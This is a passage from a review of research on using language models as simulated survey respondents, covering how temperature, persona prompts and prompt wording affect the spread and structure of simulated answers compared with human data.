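| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 4.03 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.94 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 3.66 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

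Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doubles the variance of the answers, which could easily bring it up to the human level. It also pulls the mean towards the middle of the scale, whatever people think. The correlation between separately asked items stays at zero, because temperature changes the probabilities for each item but doesn't link one draw to another.

Temperature also has little effect when the model is nearly certain. If one of five answers has a probability of 99.99% and the other four share the rest equally, a temperature of 2 only lowers the top answer's probability to 98%.

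Some studies give each simulated respondent its own temperature, which creates a lasting difference between respondents. They differ in how erratically they answer, and their averages differ only as a side effect. In the example, a respondent at temperature 1 averages 3.94 on items of this kind and one at temperature 2 averages 3.66. In a sample split evenly between the two, that gap would account for about 2% of the variance.

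Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, used this design to test whether runs resemble a population. They ran three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4) 401 times each, with temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1, and treated each run as a participant. In each run, the model answered two personality questionnaires, 102 items in total, in a single prompt. A sample of 365 people answered the same items.

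Peereboom and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together across respondents. In people, items about the same trait should form a group, and in the human answers to the first questionnaire they mostly did, although the fit to the published six-trait structure was mediocre. In the answers from GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4, most of the groups made no psychological sense. The largest group consisted almost entirely of items worded so that agreement indicates less of the trait, which suggests that runs differed more in how they handled the wording than in personality. The newer GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the team couldn't use factor analysis on its answers.

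In an especially implausible result, GPT-3.5 runs that scored higher on honesty and humility also scored higher on traits such as sadistic cruelty, with correlations of about 0.4, whereas the human correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the analysis with 401 runs at each of ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure, so the varied temperatures don't fully explain the odd groupings. The items shared a prompt, so each run could have answered as a coherent respondent. All three models are now old, and the study is best read as evidence that repeated runs don't automatically produce coherent individuals.

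### How much variety do runs produce?

Temperature can directly change how much a model's answers to one question vary, but they often still vary less than people's answers. Park and colleagues tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 in place of human participants, using about 1,000 runs per study at a temperature of 1. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer to a central question in all or nearly all runs, so the team could not do the planned analysis. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions about politics, morality and economic preferences as if they had one right answer.

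Even when a model gives nearly the same answer in every run, that answer can depend on the order of the options. Park and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 identified as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when they reversed the order. Its free-text answers varied more, with long-term goals that ranged from speaking fluent Spanish to becoming a freelance software developer. Variety in the wording or details of replies is therefore weak evidence of variety in judgment.

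Raising the temperature doesn't reliably make a model's answers more varied. After Llama 3.3 70B had given every "only" sentence the maximum rating, Brousse and Radpour tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on a subset of their sentences, with 20 runs for each combination. The ratings barely changed, which is what the formula predicts for a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer.

Temperature did have an effect in a study of word associations by Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*. They gave three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 a cue word, such as "beach", and recorded the first word each model returned. They ran each of 490 cues 100 times per model and temperature, and compared the answers with those of about 100 people per cue. They also scored how typical the answers were, with a high score meaning that the model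 mostly gave words that were popular among the human participants.

| | Temperature | Different answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At a temperature of 2, Mistral came close to the human number of different answers, but many of them were words that people rarely or never gave. Qwen's answers barely changed. At a temperature of 1, it answered "beach" with "sand" in all 100 runs, while 47% of people did so and the rest gave 29 other words. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models behave more like a single typical person. But they compared only three models, each from a different family, so other factors could also explain the difference, such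 as post-training, which can narrow the range of a model's answers.

A fairer test uses the best temperature for each model in the comparison. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this in a study of how people and models apply rules, such as whether a guide dog breaks a restaurant's "no dogs" rule. For each of four models, they tried ten temperatures and kept the one whose spread of answers came closest to the human spread. The best settings ranged from 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus to 1.8 for GPT-4o.

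In the main experiment, with data collected by January 2025, the average standard deviation for a question was 1.16 among people, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. The other two models, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, reached about 0.70, and their difference from the human figure was not statistically significant. Nunes and colleagues chose each model's temperature based on only ten answers per question at each temperature, so they may have missed the best one. But GPT-4o's temperature was already close to the practical limit, because more than a quarter of its answers failed an attention check or were otherwise unusable.

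More recent models show the same shortfall. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine cognition, tested models including Gemma 4 26B. It found that repeated runs at a temperature of 1 concentrated on one answer and showed only a fraction of the human variation, even for models that predicted the human average reasonably well. In the experiment by Suchecki and Florès, persona prompts left some of the variance between people unexplained, and the variance between GPT-5-mini's runs was 12% of that unexplained variance.

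### When higher temperature brings the spread closer

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report an early exception in *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*. They asked GPT-3.5 who "she" refers to in short stories such as "Ada talked with Eva. She...". Each simulated participant had its own temperature between 0.2 and 1 and saw its own earlier answers, as a human participant would remember theirs.

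| | Variance, humans | Variance, varied temperature | Variance, named participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Second experiment | 0.034 | 0.043 | – |
| Third experiment | 0.020 | 0.008 | – |

In the first experiment, Lam and colleagues also tried giving the participants names and countries, such as a Mr. Smith living in England, but this produced no more variety than temperature did. In the second, varying the temperature produced about as much variance as the human sample had, but the same method produced much less variance than people did in two other experiments that used similar stories.

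The strongest evidence for temperature comes from operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock to order. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine published experiments with language models and compared their answers with those of human participants. At ordinary settings, the models often reproduced the direction of an effect, but their answers clustered on a few values. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the total mismatch in four of the experiments.

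Zhang and colleagues then tried nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4 on Qwen2.5 32B, along with other settings that limit which tokens the software can pick. They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Higher temperatures generally reduced this distance. The best combination of settings cut it by 12 to 76%, depending on the experiment, and often made it about as small as it was for larger models at their default settings.

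This is a real improvement in the shape of the distribution, but the share of simulations that produced usable answers often dropped sharply above a temperature of 1.5, and the comparison left out the failed simulations. The best temperature also differed between experiments, and Zhang and colleagues found it by checking against the human answers, which a researcher who wants to replace a human sample doesn't have.

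The Wasserstein distance also ignores who gave which answer. In these many-round experiments, human answers varied both between people and from round to round for the same person. Llama 3.3 70B, when prompted to reason in stages, often settled on one quantity and repeated it. A higher temperature could make up the missing variation without matching the human proportions of between-person and within-person variation.

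Some applications don't depend on how much of the variation comes from stable differences between respondents. A company testing whether its warehouse can handle a realistic range of orders on a single day may need only the overall spread. But to find out whether the same customers will over-order every week, it needs respondents with lasting habits, and a higher temperature makes each respondent's decisions less predictable.

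## Does a persona prompt create an individual or a type?

Unlike a seed, a persona prompt changes the answer probabilities, so "You are a retired farmer" and "You are a student" can produce two respondents who still differ when a researcher asks them again. But thousands of real people fit any short description, and they disagree with one another. Simulated respondents should differ from the typical person who fits their description about as much as real people do if persona prompts create individuals, but should cluster around one answer for each description if the prompts create types.

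### Variation between and within descriptions

The law of total variance splits the variation in any set of answers into these two parts. With Y for the answer and X for the description,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first term is the variance of the groups' average answers, where a group is everyone who fits the same description. The second is the average variance within a group. In the toy example below, three farmers and three students answer one item on a 7-point scale.

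| | Farmers | Students | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Simulation that gives the typical answer | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Simulation that exaggerates | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

Both simulations consist of types, even though the second varies far more than the people do. A large total variance is therefore not evidence that a simulation contains distinct individuals.

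People who fit the same description give different answers partly because of lasting differences the description leaves out, such as upbringing, and partly because of ordinary inconsistency. Simulated respondents can vary only in the second way. Two simulated farmers described identically get the same prompt and therefore the same answer probabilities, so any difference between their answers comes from random sampling. In this sense, a persona prompt always defines a type. We need data to find out how much real people vary within each type and whether the model's differences between types are the right size.

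### One simulated respondent for each real one

In October 2026, Suchecki and Florès measured both parts with their 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a European Social Survey participant from one of 28 countries. The persona prompt listed 31 facts from the participant's own answers: their country, nine facts about their life, such as age, education, health and income, and their ratings of 21 personal values. The participant had rated how well each value, such as following rules or caring for nature, described them, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on topics such as trust, politics, immigration, climate and religion, each in a separate conversation.

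With six possible answers for each of 21 values, hardly any two participants share a complete profile, so the variance within a profile can't be measured directly. Suchecki and Florès estimated it with a regression that predicted each participant's answers from the 31 facts and was fitted only to other participants' answers. The variance the predictions explain estimates the first term of the law, and the remaining variance estimates the second. They did this separately for the human answers and each model's answers, and expressed all the results in units of human variance.

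| | Explained by the persona | Left over | Total | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 | 73% |

All the figures are averages over the 15 questions, so the last column differs slightly from the ratio of the others.

If the models' answers were like those of random people who fit each profile, the three rows would look alike. Instead, the persona determines the simulated answer far more strongly than it determines the answer of the person it describes, and leaves too little of the variation in answers unexplained. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

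Over-determination is different from a lack of variety. When asked whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, both models varied more than people did. Differences between personas alone produced about 1.22 times the total human variance, whereas the facts in the personas explained only 22.8% of the variance among people. On interest in politics, by contrast, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of personas, compared with 33.2% of people, which left little variation for the persona to explain.

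The leftover variance in the models' answers isn't individuality either. Gemini ran at a temperature of zero, so repeating a prompt should give nearly the same answer. Most of its 0.255 must come from effects of the persona that the regression missed, such as particular combinations of facts. For GPT-5-mini, three runs of 1,000 personas gave a run-to-run variance of 0.098, which is about two-thirds of its leftover variance but only 12% of the human figure. Stable differences between personas made up 82.5% of the total variance in its answers.

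### Close to the typical answer, far from the person

The regression on human answers also estimates the typical answer for each profile, which can be compared with the simulated respondents' answers.

| | Correlation with the typical answer | Correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own answer | 0.44 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Regression prediction | – | 0.44 |

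The simulated answers follow the typical answer more closely than real people's answers do, but contain little information about the particular person. The regression predicted individuals better, but it used thousands of human answers to the same questions, which a researcher hoping to replace a survey wouldn't have.

The two columns are mathematically connected. The prompt contains nothing about the person except the profile, so a simulated answer can match the person's only as far as it matches the typical answer for that profile. The correlation between the simulated and real answers should therefore equal the simulated answer's correlation with the typical answer multiplied by the real answer's correlation with it. That gives 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. Both are slightly below the measured values because the regression estimates the typical answer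 imperfectly.

A model that gave the typical answer perfectly would therefore still correlate at only about 0.44 with the people behind the personas. A more flexible regression, which allowed for combinations of facts, increased the explained share of human variance from 0.192 to 0.208, which puts the limit on this correlation at about 0.46. Better models can approach this limit, but only more information about the person can raise it much further.

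The claim that simulated answers are close to the typical answer also needs qualifying, because correlations ignore the overall level of the answers. Suchecki and Florès measured the average squared distance from the typical answer, again in units of human variance. It was 0.808 for people, 0.829 for Gemini and 0.773 for GPT-5-mini, so neither model was much closer than people were. GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents, for example, rated other people as fairer than the human participants did, by more than one standard deviation. The distances fell to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini only after Suchecki and Florès corrected each model's average on each question, which requires human data. On obedience, both models remained farther from the typical answer than people were even after the correction, because they exaggerated the differences between personas.

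### What happens when facts are missing

The models' answers also depended on different facts than people's did. Country accounted for 32% of the explained variation in people's answers, and personal values for 37%. In GPT-5-mini's answers, the shares were 9% and 70%. The value that accounted for the most variation was often the one closest in meaning to the question. For example, the importance of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers on whether the government should reduce income differences, but only 14% in people's. The prompt always listed the values immediately before the question, which may have increased their influence.

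Suchecki and Florès tested whether these facts drive the answers by withholding the three most influential ones for each question. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 personas in three versions: complete, with those three facts deleted, and with them marked "not recorded".

| Persona prompt | Explained by the persona | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.427 | 0.186 | 0.613 |
| Three facts deleted | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.428 |
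| Three facts "not recorded" | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.420 |

The explained variation fell by about half, as one would expect if the facts mattered. The last two columns are more informative. If an analyst ignores three facts about a group of people, the total variance of their answers stays the same, because the people haven't changed. The variance those facts explained moves into the leftover column. The same would happen in a simulation that picked people at random from those who fit the shorter description.

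In GPT-5-mini's answers, by contrast, the leftover variance barely rose, and total variance fell by about 30%. With less information about the person, the most common answer to each question made up 55% of answers on average, up from 45%. A simulation of individuals should have become less predictable.

The remaining 28 facts also gained influence, explaining 0.184 of the variation when the model had the complete persona and 0.230 when it had only those facts. In an earlier run, which removed only the most important fact, the second most important took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Individual questions differed widely from the average, though. Explained variation fell by about nine-tenths on life satisfaction but increased on the two immigration questions.

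Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who estimates a stranger's opinion from a few cues and switches to other cues when the best ones are missing. The comparison describes the pattern of answers, but the experiment doesn't show what computation produces it.

### How much could human error explain?

Real people's answers may look less predictable than simulated ones partly because people answer inconsistently, and no profile can predict random error. Suchecki and Florès couldn't measure that inconsistency because they had no repeated answers from the same people, so they tried a range of assumed reliabilities. Under each assumption, the human variance divides as follows.

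| Assumed human reliability | Explained by the persona | Lasting differences within a profile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.192 | 0.808 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.192 | 0.508 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.192 | 0.308 | 0.500 |

Even if half the variance in human answers were error, the profile would explain only 38% of the reliable variation, less than the lasting differences between people who share a profile. The corresponding figure for GPT-5-mini is 88%, after a similar correction for its run-to-run noise. The gap would close on a typical question only if human reliability were as low as 0.22, meaning that more than three-quarters of the variance was noise. Human error can therefore explain part of the over-determination, but not most of it under any usual assumption about survey questions.

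Allowing for error also changes the comparison with repeated runs. At a reliability of 0.7, GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance of 0.098 would be about a third of the human error variance. Repeated runs would then look like a better, though still inadequate, substitute for human inconsistency, but they would still provide none of the lasting differences between people.

A second result is more vulnerable to human error. Suchecki and Florès measured how many independent patterns the 15 answers contain, using the participation ratio. With λ for the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, it is

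(Σλ)² / Σλ² = 225 / (15 + Σr²),

where the last sum runs over the correlations r between each question and every other. It equals 15 if all the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini, so a simulated respondent's answers to some questions reveal more about the rest than a real person's do. A likely reason is that the same few values influence many of the simulated answers.

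But random error weakens the correlations between questions, which raises the participation ratio. If every human answer had a reliability of 0.7 and the errors were independent, dividing each correlation by 0.7 would remove the effect and lower the human figure from 9.67 to about 7.1. At a reliability of 0.5, the human figure would fall to about 4.7, below the uncorrected figures for both models. The same correction would lower GPT-5-mini's figure to about 4.1, and Gemini's shouldn't need correcting. Simulated profiles are probably simpler than human ones, but random error in the human answers could account for much of the difference.

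Both models showed over-determination despite coming from different companies, but the study used one survey, one prompt layout and only English prompts. Its prompts also had the models answer as "a consumer", an odd framing for political questions. Florès founded a company that offers simulated samples.

### When the persona explains nine-tenths of the variation

In *Stable Personas*, persona accounted for up to 92.3% of the variance in self-reports, mainly because the personas represented different levels of the trait the questionnaire measured.

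The team gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, either no persona or one of three personas with low, moderate or high symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model described a typical workday and completed an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The team repeated this 50 times for each combination of model, persona and prompt format.

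| Persona | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| High | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| None | 14.7 | 4.5 |

By the law of total variance, the persona's share is large because the four averages differ much more than conversations within a persona do. Weighted by the number of conversations, the variance of the four averages is about 118, and the average variance within a persona is about 9.5. The persona therefore accounts for 118 / (118 + 9.5), or about 93%, of the total variance, close to the published figure. If the averages had been a fifth as far apart, with the same scatter around each, the share would have been about a third.

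The prompt also nearly stated the answers, since it described the symptoms that the questionnaire asked about. In the European Social Survey, by contrast, participants differ in many small ways, and most facts in a profile are only loosely related to any one question. A share of 90% shows that models can consistently follow a clear instruction, but it doesn't show that they can tell apart two people with similar symptoms.

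This consistency also had a limit in the experiment. In conversations of 18 turns, the high-ADHD persona's self-reported score stayed at about 28. But when other models rated its symptoms from what it had said, the score fell from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 after 18. The self-reports alone would have made the persona look stable. The model may have performed the persona more weakly over time, but the drop could also have come from a change of topic or from how the raters handled longer texts.

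### The wording of the prompt

*Stable Personas* presented the same content in three prompt formats. Format accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in self-reports overall, but about 40% among the moderate personas. These scored 21.1 on average when the prompt described their symptoms in sentences, 19.3 with a paraphrase and 15.1 when the prompt listed the symptoms as numerical ratings.

The overall figure is only 0.5% because the huge differences between low and high personas inflate the total, and because the analysis estimated a single shift per format for all personas. The numerical format lowered the moderate persona's scores but raised the high persona's, so its effects partly cancelled out. In a study with personas in the middle of the range, where most people are, wording would probably account for more than 0.5% of the total.

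When personas include less information about the trait being measured, most of the variation can come from the prompt's format. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It used five personas with short biographies, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys DIY, street photography and yoga. For each persona and item, it combined five wordings of the biography, five versions of the instructions, five wordings of the item and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. These 625 prompts should all produce the same answer.

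On a Big Five personality questionnaire, switching between two equivalent prompts changed the answers of 12 of the 13 models by an average of 0.5 to 0.8 points on a 5-point scale. Random sampling did not cause these shifts, because the answer probabilities were read directly from the models. In most models, changing the instructions and answer symbols had more effect than rewording the biography or the questionnaire item.

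Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the explained variation came from these superficial changes:

artifact share = A / (A + P),

where A is the variation explained by the four features of the prompt that shouldn't matter, added together, and P is the variation explained by the choice of persona. A share above 50% means that the superficial features explain more than the choice of persona does. The persona's influence grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters, some items had an artifact share above 50%.

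This result is compatible with *Stable Personas*, although it seems to contradict it. A biography that mentions yoga and photography gives little indication of whether someone is talkative, so P is small. Small models may also be more sensitive to formatting than the leading models of 2026, which Schwager and colleagues didn't test. They also had no human comparison, although people's answers change with question wording too. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested other small models and found that the format of the task affected the answers of 41 personas more than temperature did. But those were mostly knowledge questions with right answers, not questions about attitudes.

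Crossing every persona with every prompt format, as in a G study, keeps such effects from passing for personality.

### A country label restores averages, not individuals

The difference between a type and an individual is especially clear when the type is a nationality. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) used two small open-weight models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, to simulate the answers of 685 European Social Survey participants from each of 30 countries to 42 items.

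Wang started with prompts that gave only a participant's gender, age and year of birth. For each item, Wang compared the 30 countries' simulated averages with the real ones. The median correlation for Qwen was −0.03, so the prompts contained no useful information about national differences. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and a prompt with only the country's name did equally well. Adding facts about education, income, politics or family did not consistently improve the results.

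A wrong country name made the results worse than no name. On items whose scale ran in the expected direction, the median correlation with the participants' real country fell from 0.40 to 0.34. The country name therefore does more than identify the survey as European.

The simulation captured almost none of the differences between people from the same country. The median correlation between simulated and real answers within a country never exceeded 0.028 in the main experiment, while a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs. The model in effect produced 30 national types and added noise to each. Suchecki and Florès found higher correlations with individuals, but they used newer models and included personal values in the prompts. Their correlations also include differences between countries,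 which Wang's exclude.

Some of the failure came from the answer format. When the prompt gave only a range of numbers, Qwen often ranked countries backwards on items where a high number means disagreement. Naming the two ends of the scale in words largely corrected this. On the 22 items in that test, it also raised the median correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below what the regression achieved.

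Even Qwen's national averages weren't good enough to replace a survey. The average of each country's neighbours, which requires no language model, ranked countries about as well and was much closer to their actual values. With every scale converted to 0–1, the median error was 0.056 for the neighbours' average and 0.180 for Qwen.

### Personas help most where people disagree

Persona prompts that create types rather than individuals are still useful when real groups differ, because without a persona prompt, a model gives every simulated respondent the same answer probabilities.

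Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested when persona attributes improve alignment most. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the ten questions with the most disagreement and the ten with the most agreement from each survey. Each persona consisted of five facts about a real participant. The team compared the distributions of simulated and human answers.

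With personas, the models matched the human distribution better on questions where people disagreed than on questions where they agreed. Without personas, the reverse was true. Fröhling and colleagues had predicted this. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model's default answer is often right, and adding facts about each person can only move some simulated respondents away from it. When people are divided, the default can match only one side, and the model needs those facts to produce the other answers. Over-determination would add to the effect, because exaggerating the differences between types does more harm when the real differences are small.

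Personas worked best when the team chose the five facts most closely related to the answers in the survey data. They worked less well when the team prompted language models to pick the most useful facts, and the models' selections often changed from one run to the next. Finding the best facts therefore requires human answers to the same question or a similar one, which limits the method's value as a replacement for surveys.

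Fröhling and colleagues measured only whether the overall distribution was right. On a divided question, a few well-chosen types can produce that distribution without any variation within them. For example, 70% of one party's voters and 30% of another's might support a policy. If the parties are equally large, a simulation in which everyone in the first party says yes and everyone in the second says no gets the total of 50% right. But it gets 30% of the voters wrong and removes all disagreement within the parties.

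## Are simulated populations as varied as real ones?

A simulated population can be less varied than a real one in several ways, each of which needs its own measure. Answers to a single question may cluster on one or two options. Answers to different questions may correlate so strongly that one predicts the rest. Or the answers to each question may have a realistic distribution while whole kinds of people, recognisable only by their full set of answers, are missing.

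### Spread on single questions

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a ratio of 0.5 means the simulated answers have a quarter of the human variance.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that samples simulated with ChatGPT could match human averages but varied too little and led to different regression estimates than human data did. That model is long out of date, but newer models have the same problem.

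*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 Singapore participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each persona prompt gave 14 demographic facts about one participant. The model answered 27 items on immigration and ethics 30 times for each persona, at a temperature of 1. The team did this once with the questionnaire split across several conversations and once with it all in one prompt.

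The simulated standard deviation averaged 24% of the human one with the split questionnaire and 23% with the single prompt. These figures are ratios of standard deviations, though the paper sometimes calls them shares of variance. Squaring the ratio for each of the 19 ethics items and then averaging gives about 9% of human variance. The table shows some of these items from the split version, rated from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable").

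| | Average, people | Average, simulated | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |

On eight of the 27 items, the standard deviation of the simulated answers rounded to 0.00. The simulated Singaporeans all condemned benefits fraud completely, though real Singaporeans are far from unanimous about it.

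A larger comparison of models found a smaller shortfall. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees to 37 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They compared the models' answers to 68 items about work with data from 263 employees surveyed in 2020. The median model's standard deviation was 0.55 times the employees' on items about work performance and 0.47 times on items about work engagement, or about 30% and 22% of human variance. The models chose the midpoint of the scale more often than people did and the ends less often.

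When a question lets people tick several options, too little variation among simulated respondents can mean that nobody ticks a particular option. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found that this happened in 66 of 128 cases across three questionnaires and several models, with panels of up to 500 simulated respondents. For example, nobody in the panels of two out of five models reported having been to an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents.

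The models could still assign those options a nonzero probability. When Doudkin asked the same personas how likely they were to tick each option, none of the 128 averages was zero. He also asked the models, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The average error was 6.3 percentage points, about half that of the simulated panels (12.4), so a good match to published percentages doesn't show that a model has simulated any individuals. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs, a company in this field.

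### Connections between questions

People's views on related questions are only loosely correlated. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, found stronger correlations in simulated employees' answers. It added newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, for a total of 47. The average correlation between two items was 0.36 in the median model's answers, compared with 0.22 for all 263 employees and 0.25 for the 100 whose profiles the models received. The largest single pattern in the answers accounted for 49% of the variance in the median model, compared with 28% among the 263 employees. A simulated employee who was positive about one aspect of work tended to be positive about all of them.

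Random error in the human data could again explain some of this difference. At a reliability of 0.7, correcting for it would raise the human average from 0.22 to about 0.31. But error doesn't easily explain another result from the 37-model audit, which used HTMT, the typical correlation between items from different subscales divided by the typical correlation between items from the same subscale. Random error of equal size on every item weakens both correlations by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio. A ratio above 0.85 suggests that two subscales don't measure distinct things. The ratio exceeded 0.85 for 33% of subscale pairs in the human data and, on average, 67% in the models' data.

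Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same tendency in political and social attitudes. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of the US public, on 52 items. They measured "constraint", political scientists' term for how far one of a person's beliefs limits the others, partly by the share of variance that the largest pattern in the answers explains. Constraint was substantially higher in the simulated respondents than in people. Holding demographic traits constant reduced it much more in the models than in people, so those traits account for much of the excess. This fits the earlier finding that European Social Survey personas produced answers with fewer independent patterns than people's.

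Simulated answers are sometimes too weakly connected, however. In the Singapore study, links between immigration items were weaker than in the human data, by 0.17 with the split questionnaire and 0.12 with the single prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Links between ethics items were slightly too strong, by 0.06 and 0.02. Lam, Voo and Ma had to leave out items on which the simulated answers didn't vary, since such items can't be associated with anything.

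They also checked whether the questions most strongly linked in the human data were the most strongly linked in the simulated data. The correlation between the two sets of links was 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 for ethics, whereas random resamples of the human data scored above 0.99. The simulated answers therefore differed from the human ones in which questions were linked, as well as in how strong the links were.

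### Why a reliability score can hide missing people

Researchers often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of a total score from how consistently people answer the items. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × [1 − Σσ²(i) / σ²(total)],

where σ²(i) is the variance of item i and σ²(total) is the variance of the total score. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more than that sum, and alpha approaches 1.

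Alpha depends only on the ratio of the item variances to the variance of the total. If every answer moves 30% closer to its item's average, all of these variances fall to 49% of their former size. Their ratio, and therefore alpha, stays the same even though about half the variance is gone.

*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) simulated a Korean survey of digital skills. Song and Hong gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 1,300 personas whose age, sex, education and region matched the population. The model rated each persona's ability to do seven tasks on a computer and seven on a mobile device, from 1 for "not at all" to 4 for "very much". The human data came from 6,245 adults.

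| | Computer, people | Computer, simulated | Mobile, people | Mobile, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Sum of item variances (people = 1) | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Variance of total score (people = 1) | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Lowest category on all seven items | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

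The formula reproduces the computer result. A human alpha of 0.965 on seven items means the item variances add up to 17.3% of the variance of the total. In the simulation, this share becomes 17.3% × 0.45 / 0.41 = 19.0%, which gives an alpha of 7/6 × (1 − 0.190) = 0.945.

The missing variance was mostly among people with the fewest skills. Among adults aged 60 and over with no more than primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every computer item, but none of the matching personas did. A test developer who relied on the simulated data would have merged the two lowest answer categories because almost no personas chose the lowest. Merging them in the human data raises the share of people with the lowest possible computer score from 13.7% to 25.8% (before survey weighting), so the test could no longer distinguish between many of them.

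Song and Hong found that adding details about each persona's device access and internet use helped only a little, raising the lowest category's share to about 1.3%. Even when the prompt stated that the person had not been online in the past month, the model gave the lowest answer to computer items only 17% of the time, compared with 78% for real people in that position. It usually chose "not really".

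### Whole answer profiles

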